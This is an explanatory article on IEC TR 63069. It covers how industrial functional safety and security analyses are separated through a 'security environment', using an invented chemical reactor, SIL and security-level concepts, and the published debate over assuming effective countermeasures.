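# The security environment in IEC TR 63069: separating safety and security work in industry and in AI

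## What are functional safety and industrial security?

Functional safety and industrial security are branches of engineering for automated plants such as chemical works, refineries and power stations. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, such as a valve that must close when the pressure in a vessel rises too far. Industrial security protects the computers and networks that run such plants against people who would misuse them. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a worldwide body for electrical and electronic standards, publishes a separate family of standards for each field, IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for security.

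In May 2019 the IEC published IEC TR 63069, a technical report of about thirty pages on how to use the two families together. Its central idea is the "security environment", an area in which all relevant security protections are in place and effective, so that safety engineers can do their own analysis inside it. CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020) is the European edition of the report and collects the vocabulary of both fields.

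### A reactor and its protection

The running example is an invented plant where a chemical company operates a reactor. The reaction gives off heat, so the pressure rises if the cooling falters. In IEC 61508, the reactor is the *equipment under control*, the machinery that does the productive work. An ordinary control system reads the temperature and pressure and adjusts the feed and the cooling. The reactor and its control system together carry some risk, and the purpose of added protection is to reduce that risk to a tolerable level.

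The company has installed a separate *safety instrumented system* for this. According to Rausand's university lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*, such a system has three types of element: sensors, a logic solver and actuating items such as valves or brakes. In the reactor, these are a pressure sensor, a small dedicated computer (the safety controller) and two valves. When the pressure reaches a fixed alarm point, the controller shuts the feed valve and opens a vent. This high-pressure trip is the plant's *safety function*, an action that brings the process to a *safe state* or keeps it there. Here the safe state is a reactor with no feed and falling pressure. In some processes, a safe state may exist only while something keeps controlling the equipment, as with an aircraft in flight. The system must also avoid interrupting the plant when nothing is wrong.

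The reactor's pressure reaches the alarm point about once in ten years, or 0.1 demands a year. On average, the trip fails to act on one demand in 200, which gives it a *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) of 5×10⁻³. The pressure takes two seconds to rise from the alarm point to the rupture point, so the sensor, controller and valves must all act within that time. Because the safety controller's program has to be maintained, there is also an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer with the vendor's programming software, from which an engineer can rewrite the program.

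### Failures and safety integrity levels

The specification of a safety function covers what has to happen and how dependably it has to happen. The hazard analysis determines the first, and the risk assessment determines the second, which is called *safety integrity*. In an overview of IEC 61508, IEC (2022) gives an example close to the invented reactor, in which a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and the function should achieve a risk reduction of 150.

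Safety functions fail in two ways. Random hardware failures come from ageing and stress. Engineers can't predict when a given valve will stick, but they can measure the fairly steady rate at which a large number of similar valves stick. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as an error in the software or the specification, and only a change to the design, the procedure or the documentation will remove it. If a programmer enters the wrong alarm point, the trip will miss every demand that depends on it, and a second controller with the same program will miss them too.

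Systematic failures cause a large share of incidents involving control systems. IEC's overview cites a study of 34 such incidents by the British safety regulator. The primary cause lay in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so nearly two thirds of the failures were present before the plant went into operation. Changes after commissioning were the primary cause in another 20%. These proportions are rough, since each incident accounts for about three percentage points.

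The *safety integrity level* (SIL) grades how dependable a function has to be, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For functions with rare demands, IEC 61508 ties each level to a band of PFD:

| SIL | PFD (low-demand functions) | Risk reduction (1/PFD) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 |

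The reactor's trip, at 5×10⁻³, falls in the SIL 2 band with a risk reduction of 200. Rausand defines "low demand" as demands that come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the proof tests, which check for hidden faults. At 0.1 demands a year, the reactor qualifies if the company tests the trip at least once every twenty years, though it should probably test far more often. When demands are more frequent than the definition allows, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead.

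A SIL belongs to a safety function, not a device, so a "SIL 2 controller" is only a controller that could support functions up to SIL 2. Reaching a SIL also takes more than a low enough PFD, because IEC 61508 has rules for avoiding systematic faults and limits what engineers may claim for equipment without redundancy. For example, a complex subsystem in which between 60% and 90% of random failures are either harmless or detected can support SIL 1 without redundancy, but SIL 2 only if it still works after one hardware fault. Such rules are needed because, according to a note to the definition of safety integrity in CENELEC's text, engineers can quantify some failures, random hardware failures in particular, but safety integrity also depends on many factors that they can judge only qualitatively.

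### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the part of IEC 62443 on risk assessment, has the analyst begin by drawing a boundary around the system and dividing its contents into zones and conduits. A *zone* is a group of assets with common security requirements. A *conduit* is a group of communication channels that connects zones. The procedure includes steps for separating business computers from control equipment, and for separating safety-related assets, wireless devices and temporarily connected devices.

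In the reactor plant, the safety controller, its sensor and its valves would form one zone, the ordinary control system another, and the office network a third. The workstation is harder to place. If it is outside the safety zone, its link to the controller is a conduit that needs protection. If it is inside, whatever brings files and updates to the workstation needs protection instead.

The analyst then lists the *threats* to each zone and conduit, meaning circumstances or events that could do harm, and the *vulnerabilities*, meaning weaknesses somebody could exploit. After estimating the consequences, the analyst sets a target security level and adds *countermeasures* until the remaining risk is tolerable. A countermeasure can be an action, device, procedure or technique, such as a password rule or a locked cabinet. Its definition includes minimising the harm an attack causes, which sounds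 much like a safety function. IEC TR 63069 adds a note that these words do not relate to functional safety, apparently to prevent this confusion.

*Security levels* (SLs) also run from 1 to 4. They match the required countermeasures to the strength of the adversary, according to IEC's background page on the series. Strictly, a zone has a set of seven grades, one for each basic requirement:

- identification and authentication
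- control over what users may do
- system integrity
- data confidentiality
- restricted data flow
- timely response to events
- availability of resources

A zone with few secrets might therefore have the levels (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), which require strict authentication but little protection of confidentiality. Older equipment that cannot support a required feature can still reach a level if the owner compensates with another countermeasure.

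SIL 2 and SL 2 look alike, but there is no conversion between them. SIL 2 stands for a band of failure probabilities and a degree of engineering rigour, while SL 2 stands for a set of requirements suited to a certain kind of opponent. The definition of a security level has changed, but neither version includes a failure rate. In the 2009 vocabulary it was the required effectiveness of countermeasures, and in 2020 it became a measure of confidence that a zone is free from vulnerabilities and works as intended.

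### Two definitions of risk

Both fields aim to reduce "risk", but they define the word differently. IEC 61508 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". IEC 62443 defines it as an expectation of loss, expressed as the chance that a particular threat will exploit a particular vulnerability with a particular consequence. IEC TR 63069 keeps both definitions and labels the word wherever the reader needs to know which one applies.

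Safety and security also differ in the losses they cover and in how tolerable risk is decided. Harm in IEC 61508 means injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, whereas the consequences in IEC 62443 also include stolen information and interrupted business. IEC's safety overview ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, while IEC's security standard lets the organisation decide what is tolerable, with advice to take legal requirements into account.

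The more important difference is that engineers usually put a number on the risk of accidental failure but not on the risk of attack. They can estimate how often the reactor's valves will stick from how often such valves stuck in the past, if conditions stay the same. Ladkin argues in *The Notion of Security Risk* that attacks can't be estimated this way. Suppose a piece of software has a flaw that lets it enter a harmful state. While nobody knows how to force it into that state, it gets there only by accident, with some frequency, and safety engineers' reasoning applies. Once an exploit exists, meaning a working method of forcing it there, harm becomes enormously more likely, and its probability depends on whether somebody has the motive, skill and access to use the exploit. These social facts can change overnight without any change in the plant. Ladkin gives the example of an intruder who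 has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to do some damage somewhere, which is a state of mind that no engineering concept can estimate.

Ladkin would grade a security risk by the remaining barriers to an attack instead of by its probability. The analyst asks whether anybody knows of the vulnerability, whether an exploit exists, whether there is a route for introducing it into the system, and whether somebody has already installed it. The answers give a level from 1 to 5, which the analyst combines with the severity of the hazard.

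This is a good argument against treating attacks as though they had a failure rate. It is weaker against rougher estimates, which IEC 62443 still relies on. The 2009 vocabulary defines risk using "probability", while the 2020 standard uses "likelihood", with a note that this may be determined subjectively or objectively and expressed in words or numbers. Analysts are to consider the attacker's motivation and capability, the history of similar threats and the attractiveness of the target, and an annex has matrices for combining grades of likelihood and severity. A competent analyst could fill in such a matrix for the reactor, but nobody can multiply the resulting "unlikely" by a PFD of 5×10⁻³. The contrast with safety is also limited, because systematic failures are hard to measure too and the PFD leaves much of them out.

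### Why the two fields had to meet

For most of their history, plant control networks had no connection to office networks. *Cyber security of OT networks* (Vardhan, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) describes how remote maintenance, plant data analysis and cheap networked sensors gradually ended that isolation. Sensors now often share a network with engineering workstations and controllers. Several common industrial protocols have no built-in authentication, and controllers often stay in service for 15 to 25 years. Isolation was never a complete defence. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, crossed into an unconnected network on USB drives. In 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety instrumented systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant.

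Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* uses a reactor much like the invented one to illustrate three ways an intruder can undermine a safety analysis. The intruder can create a hazard, for instance by letting in more reactants. The intruder can also make a known hazard more frequent, so that overheating the analysts expected once a year happens every day, or disable the safety function by blocking the sensor signals or altering the program. In the invented plant, the first two would invalidate the figure of 0.1 demands a year, and the third would invalidate the PFD. The workstation gives an intruder a direct way to disable the safety function.

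Members of the IEC committee for industrial process measurement and control raised concerns of this kind. They discussed whether to manage safety and security in cooperation, as one integrated system or as separate systems, and this discussion led to IEC TR 63069.

IEC TR 63069 is a technical report, which is an informative publication. IEC's *International Standards and other publications* distinguishes informative publications, which give background and guidance, from normative ones, which record agreement on the characteristics a product or system must have. Under the current joint rules of the IEC and its sister body ISO (ISO/IEC, 2026), a technical report may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A simple majority of the committee members voting is enough to publish one, whereas an international standard needs two thirds in favour and no more than a quarter of all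 votes against. IEC TR 63069 predates this edition of the rules and does give advice, in a clause titled "Life cycle recommendations for co-engineering", but it sets no requirements of its own for a plant to meet. After a review in early 2026, CENELEC listed the European edition under "decision to confirm", with the 2019 text unchanged.

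## What does IEC TR 63069 tell engineers to do?

IEC TR 63069 divides the work between two groups of specialists in a *layered separation*. The security group analyses the threats to a plant and puts countermeasures in place. The safety group then evaluates the safety functions, assuming those countermeasures work. Most of the remaining guidance covers the points where the two groups could interfere with each other's work.

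IEC TR 63069 contains little guidance. Clauses 4 to 8 hold all of it and fill about ten of the thirty pages that CENELEC took over from the IEC, while vocabulary fills thirteen. The IEC sells the full text for 210 Swiss francs and previews only the opening clauses. Public knowledge of the rest comes from people who had the text and quoted or summarised it, several of them in arguments on a system safety mailing list.

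### Working group 20 and its question

Working group 20 of the IEC's technical committee 65, which covers industrial-process measurement, control and automation, produced the report. The group's name includes the phrase "Framework to bridge the requirements for safety and security" in the German listing of the edition that CENELEC adopted. The 2010 parts of IEC 61508 already took into account that security can affect functional safety. The committee asked the group whether to manage safety and security in cooperation, as one system or separately.

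The group settled on mostly separate work with fixed points of cooperation. Hunter (2019), a member of the group, gives a practical reason for this in *Safety and effective or not cybersecurity countermeasures*. Speaking only for himself, he thinks it would be good to integrate the management of safety and security risks, but doesn't think it can be done.

The vocabulary already separates safety work from security work. The group took 36 of the 39 terms defined in CENELEC's text from existing standards and added "safety domain", "security domain" and "security environment". Each domain is a set of activities and their outcomes, rather than a part of the plant. Assigned people or organisations carry out the activities under IEC 61508 for safety or IEC 62443 for security. In the reactor plant, calculating the trip's PFD belongs to the safety domain and setting the workstation's password rules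 belongs to the security domain, although both tasks concern the same controller.

### The security environment

Clause 3.1.5 defines the security environment as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". By this definition, if the reactor plant's firewall lets everything through, the company has no security environment around its safety controller, not just a weak one. Somebody therefore has to check whether a particular plant has a security environment.

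The definition also leaves open which countermeasures are "relevant". Ladkin (2019), in *IEC TR 63069*, relays an answer from one of the report's authors, who wrote that the environment consists of all the countermeasures defined in the *threat-risk assessment*, the report's name for the security analysis. If the analysts overlook a threat, the environment will therefore include no countermeasure against it, unless one chosen for another reason happens to help.

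Clause 4.2, which Ladkin quotes, describes the environment as the overall collection of countermeasures that protect the operation of the safety functions, and allows it to protect other functions too. (Ladkin objects that a collection, unlike an area, has no perimeter.) The clause lists three kinds of countermeasure without ruling out others. The reactor plant might have the following:

| Where the countermeasure applies | Example in the reactor plant |
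|---|---|
| At the perimeter of the environment | A firewall between the office network and the control equipment, and a lock on the safety controller's cabinet |
| Between functional units | A rule that the safety controller accepts new programs only from the engineering workstation, and only after authentication |
| Within a functional unit | A setting in the safety controller that blocks program changes while the reactor is running |

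A company can to some extent substitute security features in its devices for protection at the perimeter, and vice versa. Peter Sieber of HIMA, a manufacturer of safety systems, explains this in Chemical Processing's *Address Safety And Security In Tandem* (2019), an article about the working group's draft. If every device in the safety application has the required security features, the perimeter may need no specific protection. If the devices lack those features, the perimeter has to cover all the security risks. A reactor with a twenty-year-old controller that can't authenticate anybody would depend heavily on its firewall and locked cabinet. Sieber adds that the communication equipment between devices needs attention in either case, because an attacker who blocks it can stop the devices from working together.

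The notes to clause 4.2 allow the environment to use *defence in depth*, meaning several layers of protection that at least delay an attacker, so that if one layer has a flaw, others can make up for it. They also state that the environment is not a zone in the sense of IEC 62443, because a zone consists of assets, whereas the environment consists of countermeasures and could cover assets in several zones.

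The reactor shows why a company might want the security environment to extend beyond the safety zone. An intruder in the ordinary control system, which has its own zone, could make the figure of 0.1 demands a year wrong without touching the safety controller. A security environment around the safety zone alone would protect the PFD but not the demand rate.

Vankeirsbilck's KU Leuven slides summarising the published report, *Co-assuring Security and Safety during Software Development*, give the wider reading some support. They describe the security environment as protecting the *essential functions*, which in IEC 62443 are the functions that maintain health, safety, the environment and the availability of the equipment under control. These include ordinary control and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the process, as well as safety functions. The slides give an emergency stop as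 an example of a safety function and logging as an example of an essential function.

### The guiding principles

Clause 5 sets out three guiding principles in less than a page. The principle of *protection of safety implementations* has two sentences, which Hunter quotes in full. One calls for countermeasures effective enough to keep threats from harming the safety functions and the systems that carry them out. The other creates the layered separation: "Evaluations of safety functions should be based on the assumption of effective (security) countermeasures."

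Safety engineers were disputing this assumption before the report came out. Hunter concedes that the group could have phrased the sentence better, and attributes the wording to the compromises of writing by consensus. As he understands the intent, a system is not safe unless it is secure, but nobody can be as certain that countermeasures work as engineers expect to be about a safety function. On this reading, security specialists should assure safety engineers that they have minimised the risk to the safety system, and only then can the engineers rely on the assumption. This arrangement is sensible, but the sentence doesn't mention any assurance, so a safety engineer could follow it without speaking to a security specialist.

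According to Sieber, the draft version was stricter and required that the remaining security risk not push the rate of dangerous failures above what the SIL allows, for example one dangerous fault per 1,000 years of operation for SIL 3. The published principle contains no such limit, and Sieber may have been giving his own interpretation of the draft. Hunter doubts that anyone could apply such a limit, because nobody knows all the vulnerabilities in a system or can predict how often determined attackers will succeed.

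The other two principles are *protection of security implementations* and *compatibility of implementations*. Their wording is not openly available, but Hunter illustrates what he takes to be their purpose with a railway interlocking, the system that prevents conflicting train movements.

Protection of security implementations means that safety functions, and the way people build and maintain them, should not create a way to bypass the countermeasures. For example, an emergency password that lets signallers into the interlocking could also let in an intruder. Compatibility of implementations concerns the reverse problem, in which a countermeasure, or an update to one, interferes with a safety function. An expired certificate might lock staff out of the interlocking during an emergency.

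Sieber's article covers the same material but reverses the order of these two principles. His version of compatibility is more procedural. He says engineers should analyse the safety impact of every modification to identify which components it affects and what they need to verify again. Under protection of security, he asks developers of safety functions to follow secure coding standards and warns against bringing unchecked laptops or portable memory into the plant for emergencies and proof tests. Hunter's titles and numbering are the better guide to the final text because he wrote after it was published, while Sieber wrote before.

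### The order of work

Ladkin reduces the substance of the report to four steps, and notes that the first and last are not necessarily explicit in the text:

1. Carry out the threat-risk assessment, and derive security requirements and countermeasures from it.
2. Define the security environment as the collection of those countermeasures.
3. Carry out the *hazard and risk analysis*, which identifies possible harm and sets the required safety functions and their SILs, on the assumption that security is assured.
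4. Develop the rest of the system from the results, as usual.

If engineers followed this order literally, the security specialists would have to protect the reactor's high-pressure trip before anyone had decided that the reactor needed one.

Sieber's sequence avoids this by starting with an overall hazard and risk analysis. Protecting people has the highest priority, but the analysis can also cover the environment, equipment, information and business continuity. The safety and security teams receive the results at the same time. The safety team develops a concept for reducing the safety risk and passes it to the security team. The two teams then iterate until they agree on a security environment, and they check the safety and security measures against each other. In Vankeirsbilck's summary of the published version, the process also begins with a high-level risk assessment, followed by parallel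 development in the two domains.

These accounts are consistent if the safety engineers work in two passes. They decide which safety functions the plant needs before the detailed security work begins. Once that work has produced a security environment, they evaluate the functions assuming that environment is effective. The assumption therefore affects the claim that the reactor trip achieves SIL 2, but not the earlier decision that the reactor needs a trip.

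### Contact between the two groups

According to Vankeirsbilck's summary, the safety risk assessment excludes security elements because the threat-risk assessment covers them. In return, every threat to a safety function should have a countermeasure. Clauses 6 to 8 are meant to keep the safety and security groups in contact while they work separately.

Clause 6 covers the plant's life cycle and includes a table of recommended activities for each stage. Safety engineers follow IEC 61508 and security engineers follow IEC 62443, in parallel. Where their measures conflict, the two teams have to reach a consensus. Vankeirsbilck notes that managing the overlap takes experts from both domains. Hunter presents this clause, with its diagram of how safety and security interact, as the group's practical alternative to integrated risk management. In Sieber's account, the teams also check that they can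 maintain their measures throughout the safety life cycle. If they can't resolve a conflict, they have to define risk reduction measures outside the system.

Clause 7 places the safety and security risk assessments within a higher-level risk assessment and has a subclause on trade-off analysis. In an exchange about modifying IEC 61508, Ladkin had asked where engineers are told to compare safety requirements with security requirements and resolve the contradictions. His example was an airport terminal. An engineer concerned only with availability would keep it open around the clock, while one concerned only with security would open it only when guards were on duty. The trade-off subclause looks like the place for such a comparison, but it is at most about a page long, and Vankeirsbilck's summary gives no method for reaching the consensus it calls for. He considers the report useful but "less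 hands-on than often desired".

The rest of clause 7 gives recommendations for the threat-risk assessment and examples of the root causes of vulnerabilities, then covers human actions that could defeat a safety function. Its headings assign "reasonably foreseeable misuse" to safety and the prevention of "malevolent and unauthorized actions" to security. For example, an operator in the reactor plant might switch off the trip during every start-up because false alarms are a nuisance. This is foreseeable misuse, which the safety engineers should expect. If a dismissed contractor switches off the same trip over the network, the action is malevolent and the security specialists are responsible for preventing it. A password on the switch might help in both cases, which is perhaps why the clause ends with a subclause on combining password protection measures.

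Clause 8 concerns security incidents, which include both threatened and actual adverse events. It covers readiness, which means preparing for incidents, and handling, which runs from detecting and reporting an incident to learning from it. The report's definition of incident response includes restoring normal operating conditions. This work also matters to safety in a plant that relies on layered separation, because an incident may be the first sign that a countermeasure was not effective.

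### The sequence in the reactor plant

The company's overall analysis finds that a reactor rupture could kill people and that a competitor could profit from a stolen recipe. Both teams receive the results. The safety team does not address the recipe theft. It decides that a high-pressure trip should shut the feed valve and open the vent within two seconds, with an integrity of SIL 2, and gives this concept to the security team.

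The security team then looks for ways someone could defeat the trip. An intruder might rewrite the controller's program from the engineering workstation, or falsify the sensor's readings. The team also considers attacks on the ordinary control system, since these could raise the demand rate. It chooses countermeasures for each case, such as the ones in the table above.

The workstation was the hardest item to place when the company drew its zones. Sieber advises putting engineering stations that can write to the safety system inside the security environment. But the workstation is an ordinary computer that needs occasional updates, and a permanent connection for them would give intruders a way in. Sieber thinks it may be better to bring updates in on portable memory that someone has checked. Operators outside the environment also need to know what the safety system is doing, so he suggests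 sending that data out through an intermediate server between two firewalls.

Next, the teams compare their measures. Suppose the security team wants a device that inspects every message from the pressure sensor, and the safety team finds that the inspection would use up too much of the two seconds. They might agree to run the sensor cable through a locked duct instead. If they found no such solution, they would need a measure outside the system, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens at a set pressure without any software.

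The safety team can now evaluate the trip. It calculates a PFD of 5×10⁻³ from the failure rates of the sensor, the controller and the valves, and checks that the design meets the other rules for SIL 2. The calculation leaves out the chance that an intruder has altered the program, because the team has assumed that the countermeasures work. The PFD would therefore be the same with or without the firewall.

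The principles still apply once the plant is running. A technician who comes to test the trip should not plug in an unchecked laptop, and an engineer who updates the workstation should first find out whether the update could affect the trip. If the company discovers an unexplained login on the workstation, its security staff handle the incident, and its safety engineers need to find out whether the program in the controller is still the one they evaluated.

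### Present status and the planned specification

CENELEC has confirmed the European edition, but the IEC decides separately what to do with its own. The text that CENELEC adopted has an IEC stability date of 2026, so the IEC committee agreed to leave it unchanged until then. The committee can then reconfirm the report, withdraw it, amend it or replace it with a revised edition.

Work on a successor has begun. The German standards body DIN lists a project titled *Framework for safety and security*, with a starting date of 25 April 2025 and the planned number DIN IEC/TS 63069. TS stands for *technical specification*, and Vankeirsbilck also describes the report as on its way to becoming one. The main change is that the planned document "specifies requirements and recommendations" for using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, while the 2019 report "explains and provides guidance" on doing so.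 A company that claimed to follow the specification would therefore have requirements to meet, which the report does not set. The new title also drops the word "functional", although the scope still refers to IEC 61508.

The same IEC committee had already tried to set requirements in this area. Its 18-page *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) gave requirements and suggestions for coordinating safety and security at typical stages of a system's life. The IEC withdrew the document in January 2025, less than four months before the new project began, though the timing may be a coincidence.

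How the new specification treats the assumption of effective countermeasures will matter beyond the document itself, because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers readers to IEC TR 63069 for guidance on coordinating safety with security. DIN's entry includes no draft text and lists no stage after the starting date, so it is unclear whether the specification will keep the assumption and, if it does, whether as a recommendation or a requirement.

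## Is it sound to assume effective security in a safety analysis?

The public dispute over IEC TR 63069 centres on the sentence that tells engineers to assume countermeasures are effective when they evaluate safety functions. Much of the dispute took place on the system safety mailing list between November 2018 and September 2019. Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, accepts the preceding sentence in the technical report, which asks for effective countermeasures, but thinks there is a lot wrong with assuming they are effective during the evaluation.

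Whether he is right depends on how engineers use the assumption. The reactor's safety team calculated a PFD of 5×10⁻³ for the high-pressure trip. Strictly, this is a conditional probability:

P(trip fails on demand | countermeasures effective) = 5×10⁻³

Read this way, the figure is correct even if the firewall is useless, because it only describes what happens when the firewall works. But the team could also take it as fact that the countermeasures work, drop the condition and record 5×10⁻³ as the chance that the trip will fail. The sentence in IEC TR 63069 allows both readings. The arguments for the sentence support the conditional figure, while most of the objections are to dropping the condition.

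### Why safety engineers want the assumption

Nobody has a failure rate for attacks. Hunter's reasons include zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can use before the vendor has a repair, and methods of attack that emerge after the analysis is finished. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019) explain in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe* why the usual mathematics doesn't help. Reliability models assume that the plant and its control system don't materially change, that component failures are independent and random, and that the people who work with the system are honest. An attacker can violate all of these assumptions at once, for example by making pumps set up an oscillation while the sensors misread. Analysts also have less data on attacks. Safety engineers learn from historical failure rates and accident investigations, but vendors often keep a software flaw secret until they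 can repair it, because attackers would read the announcement too.

Hunter adds a rule from fault trees, the diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to combinations of failures. If engineers can't establish the probability that an element will fail dangerously, they should set it to 1 and rely on something else. Under that rule, the company could claim no risk reduction from the reactor's programmable trip and would have to rely on the spring-loaded relief valve. That might be enough for this reactor, but a process without mechanical protection would have nothing to rely on. Assuming that security countermeasures are effective avoids this result.

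Ladkin also rejects probabilities for attacks but draws a different conclusion. *The Notion of Security Risk* describes a security analysis that starts from a finished safety analysis. For each hazard, the analyst looks for ways malicious action could cause it, then removes the vulnerability, adds another safety function, or adds a way to detect intruders. None of these steps requires an attack rate, so the lack of attack statistics is a good reason to leave attacks out of the PFD, but not out of the safety analysis altogether.

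A more practical reason is that expertise is divided. StJohn-Green and Wetherill think that one person will rarely have all the necessary knowledge of safety and security, though they conclude that the specialists should work in one team. In his rejoinder to Hunter, Ladkin suspects that the separation comes partly from the culture of the process industry, where safety staff were engineers who knew about fault trees and security staff checked fences and locks. Neither group, he says, finds it easy to accommodate people who talk about buffer overflows. Hunter, who describes himself as more from the security side, agreed that the two sides need to talk.

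Safety approval also needs a stable basis, because an assessor approves a particular design running a particular program. The *Technical Guide* from the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025), drafted by a panel of safety and security engineers, notes that such assurance is valid only while the system remains static. A static security environment is also commercially attractive because it gives a contract a fixed requirement and limits the contract's risk, as Oliveira (2024) observes in *Safe and Secure by design*, a set of slides from the inspection company DEKRA.

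### A device that an attacker can reprogram

David Mentré, another subscriber to the list, made the most direct argument for the assumption in the thread that Hunter later joined. He imagined a networked, software-controlled railway interlocking. If engineers can't assume that countermeasures make the device immune to network attacks, they have to consider the worst case, in which an attacker overwrites its software and can make it do anything, including cause a collision. He asked how anybody could produce a safe device without that assumption.

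Brent Kimberley answered that engineers should design the system to detect or tolerate internal failures, or to fail safe. Mentré replied that a device that detects or tolerates an attack does so because it has an effective countermeasure. He then asked how Kimberley would prevent the unsafe effects of overwritten software. This reply is fair where all the protection is in software that the attacker can replace, but it doesn't cover protection outside the attacker's reach. The reactor's relief valve, for example, has no program to overwrite and would open at its set pressure even if an attacker controlled the safety controller.

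Ladkin responded by asking what a system integrator who had to buy and install such a device would do in practice. Robert Schaefer suggested a monitored private network, disconnected from the internet, with every update passing through an intermediate machine that staff regularly erase and rebuild. Christopher Johnson of Glasgow University objected that isolation had proved very unreliable and did little against hardware tampered with in the supply chain.

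Ladkin also called the interlocking a "rotten example". Railway equipment stands beside the track and can't be fenced in as a chemical reactor can, and IEC TR 63069 is meant for industrial plants. But the argument applies equally to the reactor's safety controller, which an intruder could reprogram from the engineering workstation. The 2017 attack on a Triconex safety controller had already shown that attackers target such equipment.

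Mentré is right that the safety of a reprogrammable device depends on its security. The safety claim therefore holds only if the countermeasures are effective, but this gives no reason to believe that they are effective in a particular plant, so the integrator still has to answer Ladkin's question.

### The assumption in OPC UA Safety

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial devices, and OPC UA Safety is the part that lets safety equipment exchange messages over it. Its security clause, in OPC Foundation's *Security policy*, is four sentences long. It says the final application needs "an appropriate security environment" to protect the safety-related systems. It sets no security requirements of its own, but requires a threat and risk analysis according to IEC 62443 for the final application. Compliance tests don't cover security, on the assumption that the underlying communication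 mechanisms already provide enough of it.

This is a reasonable division of work for a component, because the people who write a protocol can't know whether a customer will use it inside one locked cabinet or across a large site. The clause is also clearer than the sentence in IEC TR 63069, because it makes the threat analysis mandatory and says at which level it must be done. But a product can pass the compliance tests without anyone testing its resistance to attack. A buyer who takes the pass as evidence of a secure connection is mistaken, and only the analysis of the finished plant can correct that mistake.

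### What counts as effective?

IEC TR 63069 gives the buyer little help with that analysis, because it doesn't explain how to recognise a security environment. Clause 4.2 describes the countermeasures as those required to "ensure" a protected environment for the safety functions. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, took "ensure" to mean that the environment has no vulnerabilities that could affect safety. He wrote that everybody would like such an environment, but that defining it, like defining a "magic money tree", doesn't help anyone to build one or prove that they have one.

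In *"Protected" Environments*, Ladkin (2018) asked the list whether anybody knew of a civilian safety-related system with such an "impenetrable" environment. He argued that, because standards are supposed to reflect the state of the art, a standards document shouldn't recommend the arrangement if there weren't many such systems.

"Impenetrable" is Ladkin's word, and the report's definition of a security environment asks only for countermeasures that are "in place and effective". In the report's vocabulary, a countermeasure may simply reduce a threat or limit the harm from an attack, so many plants could have a security environment. But this weaker meaning doesn't support the calculation. If the countermeasures only reduce the chance of a successful attack, the PFD leaves out the chance that remains. If they stop every relevant attack, the omission does no harm, but nobody can show that a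 plant has such countermeasures. This is the most serious objection to treating the assumption as a fact, and rewording the definition wouldn't remove it. The PFD can still be used as a conditional figure, as long as somebody deals with the remaining chance of a successful attack separately.

In practice, people may rely on a certificate to decide whether security is effective. Oliveira describes an integrator who builds a control system in the traditional way, hears that "it needs to be secure!" and adds the cheapest firewall with a certificate for some IEC 62443 security level. He asks whether anybody has switched on the necessary features, who verifies the security level during the safety assessment, and who updates the protection as threats change. Without good answers, the firewall may be a "ghost barrier".

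Ladkin gives the example of a whitelist, a security function that lets through only approved traffic or programs. A company wants to use one with SL 3 in a safety function with SIL 3, but the whitelist's developer writes security software and doesn't have the documents that IEC 61508 requires. The company might then declare that SL 3 corresponds to SIL 3. Ladkin reports dealing with this idea at least four times in a few years, including attempts to write it into standards. Neither the firewall's certificate nor the supposed equivalence is evidence that the countermeasures will protect a particular safety function.

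Ladkin and Thomas presented their criticism at the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium in York in February 2020. Ladkin (2020), in *IEC TR 63069, Security Environments and Security-Risk Analysis*, called the report's notion of a security environment "overly-strong" and its threat-risk assessment incomplete. Thomas (2020), in *A Comment on IEC TR 63069*, judged the report a misleading guide to the cybersecurity needs of safety-critical digital systems.

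### Ladkin's two buildings

Ladkin's example from 2018 concerns the design of equipment rather than the calculation of a PFD. A control computer is in building A and the machinery it controls is in building B, to limit the damage if a turbine destroys itself. Cables carry sensor readings to the computer and commands to the machinery, perhaps through one or two repeaters, which pass the signal on. The engineers who design the communication know that a security environment exists, so they assume everything they deal with is secure.

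They still have to protect the messages against electrical noise, so they use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using a special arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder differs. A 32-bit remainder gives excellent protection against accidents, because a randomly garbled message passes only about once in 2³² (4.3 billion) cases.

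The check doesn't protect against a person who understands it. An employee with access to a repeater can intercept a message that reports dangerous pressure, replace the reading with a normal one, calculate the matching remainder and send the message on. The receiver will accept the altered message every time, because the divisor isn't secret. Ladkin argues that encryption would have made this harder, but that the engineers had no reason to include it once they had assumed security.

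The messages need authentication more than secrecy. An authentication code resembles the CRC remainder, but calculating it takes a secret key as well as the message. Without the key, the employee could only guess, and each guess at a well-designed 32-bit code would have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. The messages would also need a counter or a time stamp to prevent the employee from recording a normal reading and replaying it later. Even these measures would not stop an employee whose job gave them the key.

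IEC TR 63069 defines an "inside attack" as one in which somebody with authorised access uses it in a way that those who granted it did not approve, so the IEC's working group did not overlook insiders. A security team that considered such an attack could require message authentication as a countermeasure, and the communication engineers would then have to build it in. The disputed sentence also covers only the *evaluation* of safety functions, whereas Ladkin's engineers use the assumption to decide on the design.

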